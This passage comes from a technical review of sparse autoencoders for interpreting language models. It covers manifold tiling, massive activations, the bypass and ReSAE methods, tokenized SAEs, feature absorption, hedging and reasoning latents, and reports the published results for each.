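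Michaud and colleagues were unsure about low-dimensional manifolds that curve through many dimensions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied one in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. When the model reads text with a fixed line width, it tracks the number of characters since the last line break. The count is a single number, but the average activations for each count lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance.

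Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers, with 10 million latents. Ten of them covered the counts from 1 to 150, which is fewer than two per dimension. Each responded to a range of counts, and the ranges grew wider towards the end of long lines. Dictionaries of three sizes learned nearly the same ranges, so a larger dictionary didn't divide the curve more finely. This is direct evidence against the pathological regime for one manifold in one model. However, Gurnee and colleagues also found three latents that covered about the same range but responded differently to the overall line width. The extra latents represented a combination of position and line width. Michaud and colleagues' model leaves out such combinations because it assigns each latent to one feature.

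### Latents that point in similar directions

If many latents cover a low-dimensional manifold, they should have close neighbours in the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues looked for these in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The latents' directions were more similar than random directions would be, but few were nearly identical. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. The researchers checked these neighbours in one dictionary, and all of them were dead. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters, so the researchers raise the possibility that latents started to cover a manifold during training and some then died.

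Their SAE for Inception-v1, an image classifier, had many more near-identical pairs. These pairs could simply be duplicates, because splitting an activation between two identical latents leaves the L1 penalty unchanged.

The lack of close neighbours in Gemma Scope is only weak evidence that high-dimensional features don't take up many latents. An eight-dimensional space has room for 240 directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart, while a plane has room for only six. A feature with many dimensions could therefore take up hundreds of latents without any pair having a cosine similarity above 0.5. The very small values of β came from spheres with six to eight dimensions.

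Dalili and Mahdavi looked instead at clusters of similar directions in published SAEs. They divided the number of latents in each cluster by the number of principal components needed to explain 80 percent of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. Even a cluster of perpendicular directions would have a ratio of at least 1.25, so the typical redundancy is modest.

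### Real concepts in Llama

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined nine continuous concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used prompts that varied colour, temperature, age, geographical location, day of the week, year, formality, sentence length or political bias. Activations for temperature and age lay roughly along lines, days formed a circle, and years formed a helix. Moving activations from one day or temperature towards the next changed the model's output smoothly, so the model uses position on these manifolds.

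They trained five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens, and analysed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each concept, they picked latents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose direction explained the most remaining variance. They reconstructed the manifold using only those latents. If a small, fixed group represented the whole manifold, the reconstruction score should stop rising once the group had as many latents as the manifold's space has dimensions. On average, it kept rising well beyond that point.

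That standard is a little too strict, because a latent can't be negative, so an SAE may need two per dimension. The activation patterns give clearer evidence of tiling, in which different latents cover different parts of a manifold. On the days manifold, individual latents responded most strongly near particular days. On the years manifold, some latents fired for years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. This kind of code can use few latents, since ten for the last digits and 20 for the decades would be enough to identify any of 200 years.

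Bhalla and colleagues use "dilution" for the usual outcome, in which many latents with overlapping ranges represent the same manifold and no compact group accounts for all of it. In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, four of them present in each activation, TopK SAEs represented manifolds most compactly with about four active latents. Latents served unrelated manifolds when fewer were active, and many redundant latents fired for each point when more were. A high L0 can therefore encourage redundancy, although too tight a limit hurt the representation of Dalili and Mahdavi's 16-dimensional features. The number of latents that can be active matters in both experiments, but Michaud and colleagues' model includes only the width.

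The Llama results don't estimate β. They average over SAEs of both widths, so they can't show whether a manifold takes up more latents in a wider dictionary. They also don't measure whether the SAEs failed to represent other concepts as a result.

### When fine positions matter

Tiling is wasteful only if the distinctions it preserves aren't needed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten position latents show why those distinctions might matter. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the model is 42 characters into a line with a limit of 50, and the next word with its full stop would need ten more, so the model has to predict a line break. A single latent for "in the middle of a line" would be useless because the decision depends on a difference of a few characters. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the position information with that for a different character count, the model's line-break prediction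 changed accordingly.

The same ten latents are irrelevant to detecting harmful requests, but they are a trivial fraction of the dictionary's 10 million. Even a manifold that used more latents would harm the detector only if those latents would otherwise have represented something the detector needed.

Tiling can also distort a distinction without displacing anything. In a published SAE for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that responded selectively to month names. One of these latents might be enough to detect mentions of March, but detecting any month would require finding and combining many of them.

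Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative to the standard SAE makes latents fire in groups, so that one group can represent a whole manifold. They compared it with standard SAEs on GPT-2, using ten families of concepts such as weekdays, countries and colours. For each family, they chose the units that best detected it and trained a classifier to identify the member from those units' activations. One group of six latents gave 86.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.9 percent for up to six latents from the best standard SAE. With up to 24 latents, the standard SAE reached 86.7 percent, so it had kept much of the information about individual members but spread it over more latents. The grouped SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly less well, and written descriptions predicted its activity less accurately.

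## Dictionaries trained after a dominant component is removed

Month names need several latents because they point in different directions around a ring. A feature that lies along one straight line should need only one latent, or two if its value can be positive or negative. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that SAEs often use dozens of latents for a single line if it is strong enough. They then subtracted the component along that line from the activations before training. Of the tests in the first section, this one matches the causal claim most closely.

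### One direction with nearly all the variance

In many transformers, a few tokens have activation vectors far larger than all the others, and most of the difference comes from a handful of coordinates. Researchers call these massive activations. Early layers produce them, often on the first token of a text. The tokens that carry them act as attention sinks, meaning that later tokens attend heavily to them almost regardless of the text's content.

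Such a component can dominate the variance even though it is rare. Suppose 1 token in 50 carries a component 100 times as strong as everything else in a typical activation. By the p a² rule, its variance is 0.02 × 100² = 200, compared with 1 for the rest, so the component accounts for about 99.5 percent of the total variance.

Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1) held 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The share was highest in Qwen-2.5-7B, where fewer than 2 percent of tokens have unusually large activations.

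### How a dictionary scores 99.96 percent

Let w be PC1's share of the variance, and let u₁ and u₂ be the fractions that a dictionary leaves unexplained along PC1 and in everything else. The two parts are perpendicular, so

$$\text{unexplained variance} = w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_2$$

The SAEs reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is negligible. In Qwen, w is 0.99888 and u₂ is 0.33, so the unexplained variance is 0.00112 × 0.33, or about 0.0004. The dictionary therefore explains 99.96 percent of the total variance but misses a third of the variance outside PC1. A dictionary that reproduced only PC1 would explain 99.89 percent of the total.

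| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance, as reported | Explained variance outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 78.3% |

The highest reported score belongs to the dictionary that reproduces the least of the remaining structure.

Many published dictionaries largely avoid this problem. Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of the error outside PC1 to the total error, each as a fraction of the corresponding variance. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for the first Gemma Scope collection, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. Some developers rescale each activation before training, which stops a few very large ones from dominating the loss. The developers of Qwen Scope, a collection for newer Qwen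 models, instead left the largest activations out of training. Qwen Scope's median ratio was about 99 on all tokens, but at the early and middle layers it fell to about 1.03 once Delisle and Tan excluded the largest 0.8 percent of activations.

### Dozens of latents for a single line

Two latents can reproduce PC1 without either pointing along it. Suppose they lie in the same plane as PC1, one tilted 60 degrees to each side of it. To reproduce a component of size a, each needs strength a. Each then contributes a/2 along PC1, and their sideways parts cancel. A single aligned latent would need only half the total strength, but a TopK SAE does not penalize strength and has many active slots to fill.

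Separate training runs produce different sets of tilted latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Each of their dictionaries had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1 percent of the live latents. Doubling the width of the GPT-2 dictionary left the number of tiles about the same, so tiles hardly reduce the width available for other features.

They take up far more of the active slots. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents were partly aligned with PC1 in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. (The criterion for alignment was loose, since it admits latents up to 84 degrees away from PC1. Some of these latents may represent other structure too.)

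Tiles also look very important when researchers test latents by deleting them one at a time. In the example above, deleting one latent leaves a sideways error of 0.87a, which can be very large when a is a massive activation. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much deleting each one worsened the model's predictions, then checked whether the top 50 had a close match in another training run. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 had no close match, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

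### Training without PC1

The bypass method first subtracts the mean activation. If x is the centred activation and v the unit direction of PC1, the SAE then trains on

$$x - (v^\top x)\,v$$

After the SAE reconstructs this remainder, the method adds back the mean and the PC1 component. The language model therefore still receives PC1 intact, but the dictionary no longer has to represent it.

Among models whose top-ranked latents had recurred less often than the average latent, the share of the top 50 with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Most of this increase comes from the ranking rather than from a better dictionary. Delisle and Tan got almost the same result from their original dictionaries by leaving the PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, the share of latents with a match stayed between 44 and 68 percent.

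A grammar test leads to the same conclusion. The test changed the values of five latents chosen from the top 50 to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject changed. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking. It worked in 37.5 percent of cases with bypass, and in 31.9 percent with the original dictionary once the PC1-aligned latents were excluded. The original dictionary therefore already represented the relevant distinction, but a poor choice of latents had hidden it.

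Higher agreement between runs doesn't show that capacity was freed either. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on latent strength to the ordinary GPT-2 SAE, agreement among the top 50 rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent and reconstruction barely changed, but the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300.

Reconstruction error outside PC1 is better evidence. It fell in all nine models for which they report it, by 33.9 percent in Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the others. Bypass uses one extra number, the PC1 coefficient, so they repeated the test in four models with one fewer active latent. In Qwen, 99 percent of the reduction remained, compared with 68 to 80 percent in the other three.

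The size of the gain on ordinary tokens follows the number of slots that PC1-aligned latents had occupied there.

| Model | PC1-aligned latents active on an ordinary token | Reduction in error, ordinary tokens | Reduction in error, massive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.3 | 0.8% | 61% |
| GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1.9% | 57% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26.9 | 15% | 88% |

We would expect this pattern if these latents crowd out others when L0 is limited. Three models are too few to establish this explanation, but the large gains on massive tokens, where these latents had taken nearly every slot, also support it.

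Freeing latents without removing PC1 gave no such benefit. In another GPT-2 experiment, Delisle and Tan started training with one latent already pointing along PC1. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, but the error outside PC1 rose from 14.9 to 16.5 percent. The number of live latents also fell by about a quarter, so the dictionary didn't use the freed latents.

### Better reconstruction, almost the same classification

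Bypass also reduced the damage reconstructions do to the language model's predictions, by 44 percent in Qwen and by between 0.6 and 11 percent in the other models. Delisle and Tan tested classification on four sets of labelled texts: film reviews, news articles, product reviews and short messages expressing emotions. For each set, they chose the 20 latents most informative about the labels in the training examples, averaged each latent's activation over up to 64 tokens, and fitted a linear classifier.

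| Model | Error outside PC1 | Damage to the model | Accuracy with 20 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −33.9% | −43.8% | +0.38 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.9% | −3.2% | −0.17 points |
| GPT-2 | −2.2% | −8.3% | −0.31 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | −1.6% | −10.4% | +0.95 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.8% | −2.8% | +0.26 points |

Classification improved much less than reconstruction. In Qwen, the 95 percent interval for the change in accuracy runs from −0.12 to 0.89 points, so accuracy may not have improved. Classification improved most in Pythia-1.4B, where reconstruction hardly improved.

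One likely reason is that two-thirds of the reduction in error in Qwen came from the fewer than 2 percent of tokens with massive activations. The words that reveal a review's sentiment or an article's topic are mostly ordinary tokens, for which the original dictionary already had more capacity.

Qwen's 20 bypass latents reached 79.3 percent accuracy on average, while a linear classifier on the full activations reached 86.2 percent. Competition from PC1 therefore explains very little of the accuracy gap for these small sets of latents. When the classifier used only the last token of each text, the gains were larger in two models (2.2 points in Qwen and 5.9 in Pythia-160M), but the other six changed by less than 0.6 points.

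These four tasks concern broad, common concepts, which even Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries could often detect. A larger collection, such as the 113 tasks Vafaii and colleagues used to test BeFOND, might reveal losses that don't show up in these four. Rare concepts could also behave differently.

### Irrelevant to a classifier but essential to the network

PC1 is irrelevant to these classification tasks under the definition in the first section. Removing it from Qwen's full activations changed average accuracy from 86.2 to 86.3 percent. A classifier using only PC1 reached 38.7 percent, not far above guessing.

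The network itself depends heavily on PC1. When Delisle and Tan fixed PC1 at its average value in Qwen, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, which is roughly like going from 13 equally likely next tokens to 4,600. Fixing a random direction instead raised the loss by less than 0.01. By Braun and colleagues' standard of functional importance, PC1 is among the most important directions in the model.

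A network can depend on a component that carries little information about the particular text. In Llama-3.1-8B, fixing PC1 at its overall average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61, but setting it to the average for each token's position left the loss at 2.60. The model depended on the first token's massive activation, but that activation didn't have to vary with the content. Position averages were not enough for Qwen, whose loss remained at 4.44.

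PC1 is also relevant to some simple tasks. A linear probe on Llama's activations explained 95 percent of the variance in the logarithm of a token's position, but only 74 percent after Delisle and Tan removed PC1. Someone studying how models represent position would want PC1 in the dictionary.

The active slots used for PC1 don't help a sentiment classifier, but a reconstruction without PC1 would ruin the model's predictions. Bypass carries PC1 outside the dictionary, so the reconstruction keeps it without using any active slots. This works because one number per token is enough to describe PC1.

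### Removing what earlier layers already predict

The component to remove can be much larger than a single direction. Because of the residual stream, the activations at one layer contain much of what earlier layers wrote. SAEs trained separately at several layers may therefore learn the same structure several times. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fitted a linear map with a constant offset that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one, and trained the later SAE only on the error of that prediction:

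$$r = h_{\text{later}} - (A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + c)$$

To reconstruct the later activation, they add the SAE's output to the prediction from the reconstructed earlier layer.

They compared these SAEs with ordinary ones of the same width, using four layers of Pythia-1.4B and several sets of layers in Gemma-2-9B. The classification tasks covered professions, product reviews, programming languages, news topics and the languages of parliamentary debates. Choosing latents from all the layers, they obtained these accuracies with seven layers of Gemma:

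| Latents used | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 81.7% | 85.9% |
| 5 | 86.5% | 90.1% |

In Pythia, removing the dominant component before training raised accuracy with five latents from 84.9 to 87.9 percent when each SAE could have 40 active latents, but the gain almost disappeared at 320. One would expect this if the repeated structure had been taking up active slots.

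The gains are much larger than those from removing PC1. Part of the five-latent gain might come from not picking near-copies of one latent at different layers, but that can't explain the improvement with a single latent, which might come from having a more varied pool of latents to choose from. Since the tests searched all the dictionaries together, they don't show that any one dictionary represents the relevant distinctions better.

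Poduval and colleagues also tested whether deleting latents could remove spurious information. For example, a classifier trained to recognize professions may have learned to rely on gender, and the aim is to delete the gender information but keep the information about profession. In Pythia, ReSAEs had lower average scores than ordinary SAEs in all eight comparisons. With 160 active latents and a fixed total number of deletions across all layers, ordinary SAEs scored 0.035 and ReSAEs scored −0.022. When the researchers deleted that number of latents at every layer, ordinary SAEs scored −0.013 and ReSAEs scored −0.124. They suggest that deleting ReSAE latents together can also remove information that the classifier needs.

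These SAEs did not remove irrelevant structure the way bypass did for sentiment. Information that an earlier layer predicts is redundant if that layer's dictionary is available, but it may be what a task requires. If a model detects a person's gender early and carries that information forward, training does little to encourage a later ReSAE to represent it, and someone using only that later dictionary may not find it.

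Explained variance was again a poor guide to how well the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions. In Pythia, ReSAEs explained 78 to 86 percent of the original variance, compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary SAEs. Yet when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions computed from the model's original activations, ReSAEs preserved the predictions better at every sparsity level. When errors at one layer could affect the next, ReSAEs were better only with 160 or more active latents.

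### Supplying the token separately

An earlier method removes the need to represent which token the model is currently reading. Dooms and Wilhelm (2024), in *Tokenized SAEs*, gave the SAE a table with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. If t is the current token, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat h = Dz + c + W_t$$

The encoder still receives the whole activation, including the part that reflects the token. But the latents no longer have to reconstruct that part, because the table supplies a starting point for it.

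The method followed an examination of a public SAE for GPT-2 small. An estimated 35 to 45 percent of the SAE's latents mostly reconstructed common single tokens, and almost 70 percent reconstructed common pairs. A wider dictionary didn't necessarily capture more than these common tokens and pairs. As width increased, individual latents responded to smaller sets of tokens.

With the table, SAEs on GPT-2 small reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25 percent fewer active latents. In a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, replacing activations with reconstructions increased prediction loss by 5.5 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for an ordinary TopK SAE. However, the GPT-2 table adds about 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of 12,288 latents. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary SAE with as many latents as the table and dictionary combined. In the online discussion of *Tokenized SAEs*,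 one author agreed that this would be a fair test.

Some of the freed latents represented more complex patterns. Fewer than 5 percent of the latents in the tokenized GPT-2 SAEs responded to any single token, and more needed at least three tokens of context than in a similar ordinary SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 latents from each SAE from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. The average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs, though they warn that the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

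More complex latents were not usually more abstract. When Dooms and Wilhelm sorted the first 25 latents of a tokenized SAE by type, only one followed the overall theme of a passage (film plots). Most of the others responded to parts of words, short phrases such as a unit of length after a number, or nearby punctuation. Dooms and Wilhelm didn't test whether such latents help with classification.

Some of the freed capacity went unused. The longer online version of *Tokenized SAEs* reports that 10 to 50 percent of the latents were dead in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small, in some cases twice as many as in an ordinary TopK SAE.

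## First letters and reasoning: distinctions changed by sparsity

A feature can have its own latent and still be hard to track if the latent doesn't fire when it should or responds partly to something else. Testing for these problems requires a task where researchers know the right answer for every input, such as naming a word's first letter. A language model reads a common word like "short" as a single token, not as five letters, so it can name the first letter only if it has learned which letter the token starts with. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used this task to compare SAE latents with linear probes in Gemma-2-2B.

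### The latent that misses "short"

They gave the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter of the alphabet, they fitted a linear probe to the activations on the word, then chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. They did this for more than 200 Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

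On average, the latents had a lower F1 score than the probes in every SAE. F1 combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the right words on which it fires). At a low L0, the latents had high precision and low recall, and this pattern reversed at a high L0. The best average F1 came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also differed between letters, and for rare letters such as z it was the lowest available.

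One SAE at layer 3 had a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. Another latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally would, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

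Chanin and colleagues tested whether this contribution affected the model's answer. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the others. Deleting the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while deleting any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, deleting the rest had no significant effect. On this word, the model's ability to identify the first letter therefore depended on the part of the "short" latent along the "starts with S" direction.

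This is called absorption, because the specific latent has taken over the direction of the general one. Someone who looked only at the examples that most strongly activate the main latent would not notice where it fails to activate. A latent for deception could have similar gaps, with no spelling test to reveal them.

### Why a gap lowers the loss

Let s and w be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the feature "starts with S" and w is the feature for the word "short". The activation on "short" is s + w, and the activation on other S words contains s but not w. If the dictionary has one latent for each feature, the obvious solution is for both latents to fire with strength 1 on "short". This reproduces the activation exactly, with a total strength of 2.

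Absorption gives the same reconstruction more cheaply. Chanin and colleagues describe it with a number δ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | s − δw | s |
| "Short" | w | w + δs |

On an S word other than "short", the first latent fires with strength 1 and the second stays off, as before. On "short", the first latent's strength falls to 1 − δ, because its encoder now subtracts part of w. The second still fires with strength 1, and the missing part of s comes from its decoder:

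$$(1-\delta)\,s + (w + \delta s) = s + w$$

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total strength on "short" is 2 − δ. So the sparsity penalty pushes δ towards 1, where the first latent does not activate on "short".

This version lets the second decoder direction grow longer than 1, which SAE designers usually forbid. With a fixed length, the "short" latent has to fire with strength √(1 + δ²) instead, and the total still falls from 2 to about 1.41. In a toy experiment in *A is for Absorption*, absorption was only partial when the general feature varied a little in strength. On inputs where both features had strength 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general one at 0.22, which closely matches the formula for δ ≈ 0.78.

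TopK SAEs don't penalize activation strength, but absorption still frees an active slot, which the SAE can use to reduce error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on artificial features.

Their simplest experiment shows that absorption doesn't need competition for latents. With four features and four latents, the SAE recovered every feature perfectly when the features occurred independently. The researchers then let one feature occur only when a second, more general feature was present, without changing how often the first occurred. The general feature's latent stopped firing when the specific feature was present. The derivation doesn't depend on relevance, so the sparsity penalty would have the same effect if a task needed both features.

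Irrelevant structure can still make absorption more likely. A latent for "short" can take over the S direction only if the dictionary contains such a latent. A dictionary with thousands of latents for individual words, most of which a spelling task doesn't need, offers many opportunities for absorption. A wider dictionary, the remedy for crowding out, would only add more opportunities.

### More latents, more gaps

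To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which the letter's main latents did not activate. They counted a word as a case of absorption if another latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and affected the model's answer much more than the rest did. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including those they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

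These rates are probably too low, because the count leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. The count also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. In later layers, the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so deleting latents on the word itself has little effect.

Dividing a feature is not always a problem. One Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". This is feature splitting, and a user can find both latents and combine them. For this letter, a classifier using two latents had an F1 about 0.08 higher than one using a single latent. But after absorption, the words a latent misses follow no obvious pattern, and recovering them could require a different latent for each.

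Absorption also matters for changing a model's behavior. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma give a wrong first letter by turning off the latent for the correct letter and turning on the latent for another. This worked better with the dictionaries of 16,000 latents than with those of 65,000.

### Too few active latents

Absorption becomes more common as L0 falls, but a low L0 can also damage features that have no general-to-specific relationship. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five artificial features, each present in 40 percent of activations, so two were present on average. One of the features tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly.

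They then started an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each acquired a little of A's direction. If the SAE sometimes can't activate a latent for A, adding some of A to a latent that is already active reduces the average error. When A tended to be absent while the others were present, their latents acquired some of the opposite of A's direction. Since most topics in text rarely occur together, this could affect many latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter direction.

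In a larger experiment with 50 features, 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. The SAE's incorrect dictionary therefore did much better on the training objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

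Better reconstruction at a fixed L0 is therefore not good evidence of a better dictionary if that L0 is too low. O'Neill and colleagues relied partly on this measure when they compared medical and general dictionaries.

An L0 of 18 also produced some mixed latents, but many were correct, whereas at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. An SAE that started training with too high an L0, at 20, and gradually moved to 11 learned the right features, but one that started too low, at 2, never fully recovered.

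Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured a sign of mixing, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents' decoder directions. In the toy model, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 dropped below about 200. Classifiers that used a few latents also did best, on average over more than 100 tasks, at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

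The two measures agree, so mixing is a plausible cause of poor classification at low L0, but absorption could also explain it. Absorption increases as L0 falls, and it makes decoder directions more similar because an absorbing latent contains the general feature's direction.

A single L0 probably doesn't suit every feature either. The first-letter latents did best at an L0 well below 200. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the limit was too loose for some latents and too tight for others. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity measure was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values, and they recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

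Mixing occurred in the toy model even though none of its features was irrelevant, so the limit on active latents is enough to cause mixing by itself. Irrelevant structure might still worsen it by using up active slots, as the dominant component did in Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B. An L0 high enough for the remaining features alone may then be too low. Removing the dominant component and measuring how much the other latents mix would test this.

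### Too few latents in the dictionary

A dictionary that is too narrow produces similar mixtures, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call hedging. Their simplest case has one latent for two perpendicular features of length 1. The first feature occurs alone on 30 percent of tokens, both occur together on 10 percent, and the second never occurs alone. A latent pointing along the first feature leaves an average squared error of 0.1, all of it from the second feature. If the latent tilts towards the second feature by an angle θ, the error becomes

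$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This reaches its minimum of 0.07 at about 17 degrees. The tilt makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the first feature is alone and considerably better when both are present. Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error. In the calculations in *Feature Hedging*, a sparsity penalty did not visibly change the best angle.

Hedging occurs only when the features are related. When they occurred independently, the latent pointed along the first feature alone. When they were merely correlated and the SAE had a latent for each, it learned both correctly. But if one feature always implies the other, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

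An irrelevant feature without a latent crowds nothing out, but it can still distort a relevant feature through hedging, where part of the irrelevant feature ends up in the relevant one's latent. A relevant feature without a latent would distort its neighbours in the same way, so the cause is too few latents combined with correlation, and again not irrelevance.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They also continued training the original SAE for just as long without adding latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should have moved along the new latent's direction. They measured this movement and subtracted what random directions would give.

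The movement was much larger in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero in the widest, which had 65,536. In one example, a single added latent came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most tracked the HTML attribute "rel", which often links a page to a style sheet.

This is close to the width test from the first section, since the two SAEs differed only in the added latents. It shows that extra width can correct existing latents as well as represent new features. L0 had a much smaller effect than width in this experiment. However, the method may not detect mixing caused by a low L0, because adding latents doesn't relax the limit on how many can be active.

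### Trading absorption for hedging

Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Raising L0 reduces absorption, but it lowered the precision of the first-letter latents, and it gives a person more active latents to interpret on every token.

Matryoshka SAEs change the loss instead. Their inner group of latents has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so the group's error increases when a general latent fails to fire where it should. But the inner group is a very narrow dictionary, and Chanin and colleagues found that it hedges more.

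Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the inner group's error a smaller weight so that the two effects would partly cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary.

For Gemma-2-2B, they used five nested groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and set the weight on each group's loss to a constant fraction of the weight on the next larger group's. A fraction of about 0.75 gave better classification with a few latents than either an ordinary or a standard Matryoshka SAE, and it kept absorption low. It also did better on a test of whether deleting latents affects only the intended concept. Larger fractions did better on a closely related test of removing spurious information, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They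 don't expect one set of weights to balance hedging and absorption for every feature, because the amounts of each differ between pairs of features.

### Latents that appear to track reasoning

Checking a latent for a more abstract concept, such as reasoning, is harder because no simple test shows when the concept is present, as spelling does for first letters. Researchers looking for reasoning latents often record latent activity on text in which a model works through a problem and on other text, then pick the latents whose activity differs most. But worked solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "let's", so this method would also pick a latent that responds only to those words.

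*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It models an activation on reasoning text as the sum of a fixed cue and a part that varies between pieces of reasoning. The cue lies along one direction with strength a. The varying part has an average squared strength of b² and is spread evenly over m other directions. The dictionary is ideal, with one latent for each direction.

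With an L1 penalty, the best code reduces each coordinate by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue loses λ/2 once. The varying part loses that much in every direction, and most of its coordinates may be too small to survive. Ma and colleagues prove that its average squared strength in the code is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

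Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.5 and the varying part covers 64 directions. The cue's latent fires at 0.75, which keeps 56 percent of the cue's squared strength. A typical coordinate of the varying part is 0.125, half the cutoff. The bound limits the code to 5 percent of the varying part's squared strength, and an exact calculation gives about 1 percent. The code loses this much even though both parts are equally strong in the activation and every direction has a latent.

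This result doesn't depend on which part is relevant to the task. The same penalty would help if the varying part were noise and the user needed the cue. The model is also very simplified. A trained SAE could learn latents for common patterns within the varying part, such as particular ways of correcting a mistake. It would then keep more of the variation, but would probably still lack a single latent for reasoning.

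Ma and colleagues then tested latents from public SAEs for several Gemma and Llama models and a DeepSeek reasoning model. They compared the latents' activity on ordinary web text with their activity on math solutions and answers to general questions that included written-out reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most. They found the words and short phrases that activated each latent most strongly and inserted a few into the ordinary text.

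This increased the activity of 45 to 90 percent of the latents by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which counts as a small effect. Across the 14 combinations in the main results, an average of only 44 of the 100 latents had a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations, with a range from 23 to 66. Each latent's category came from whichever insertion method worked best, which also raises the totals.

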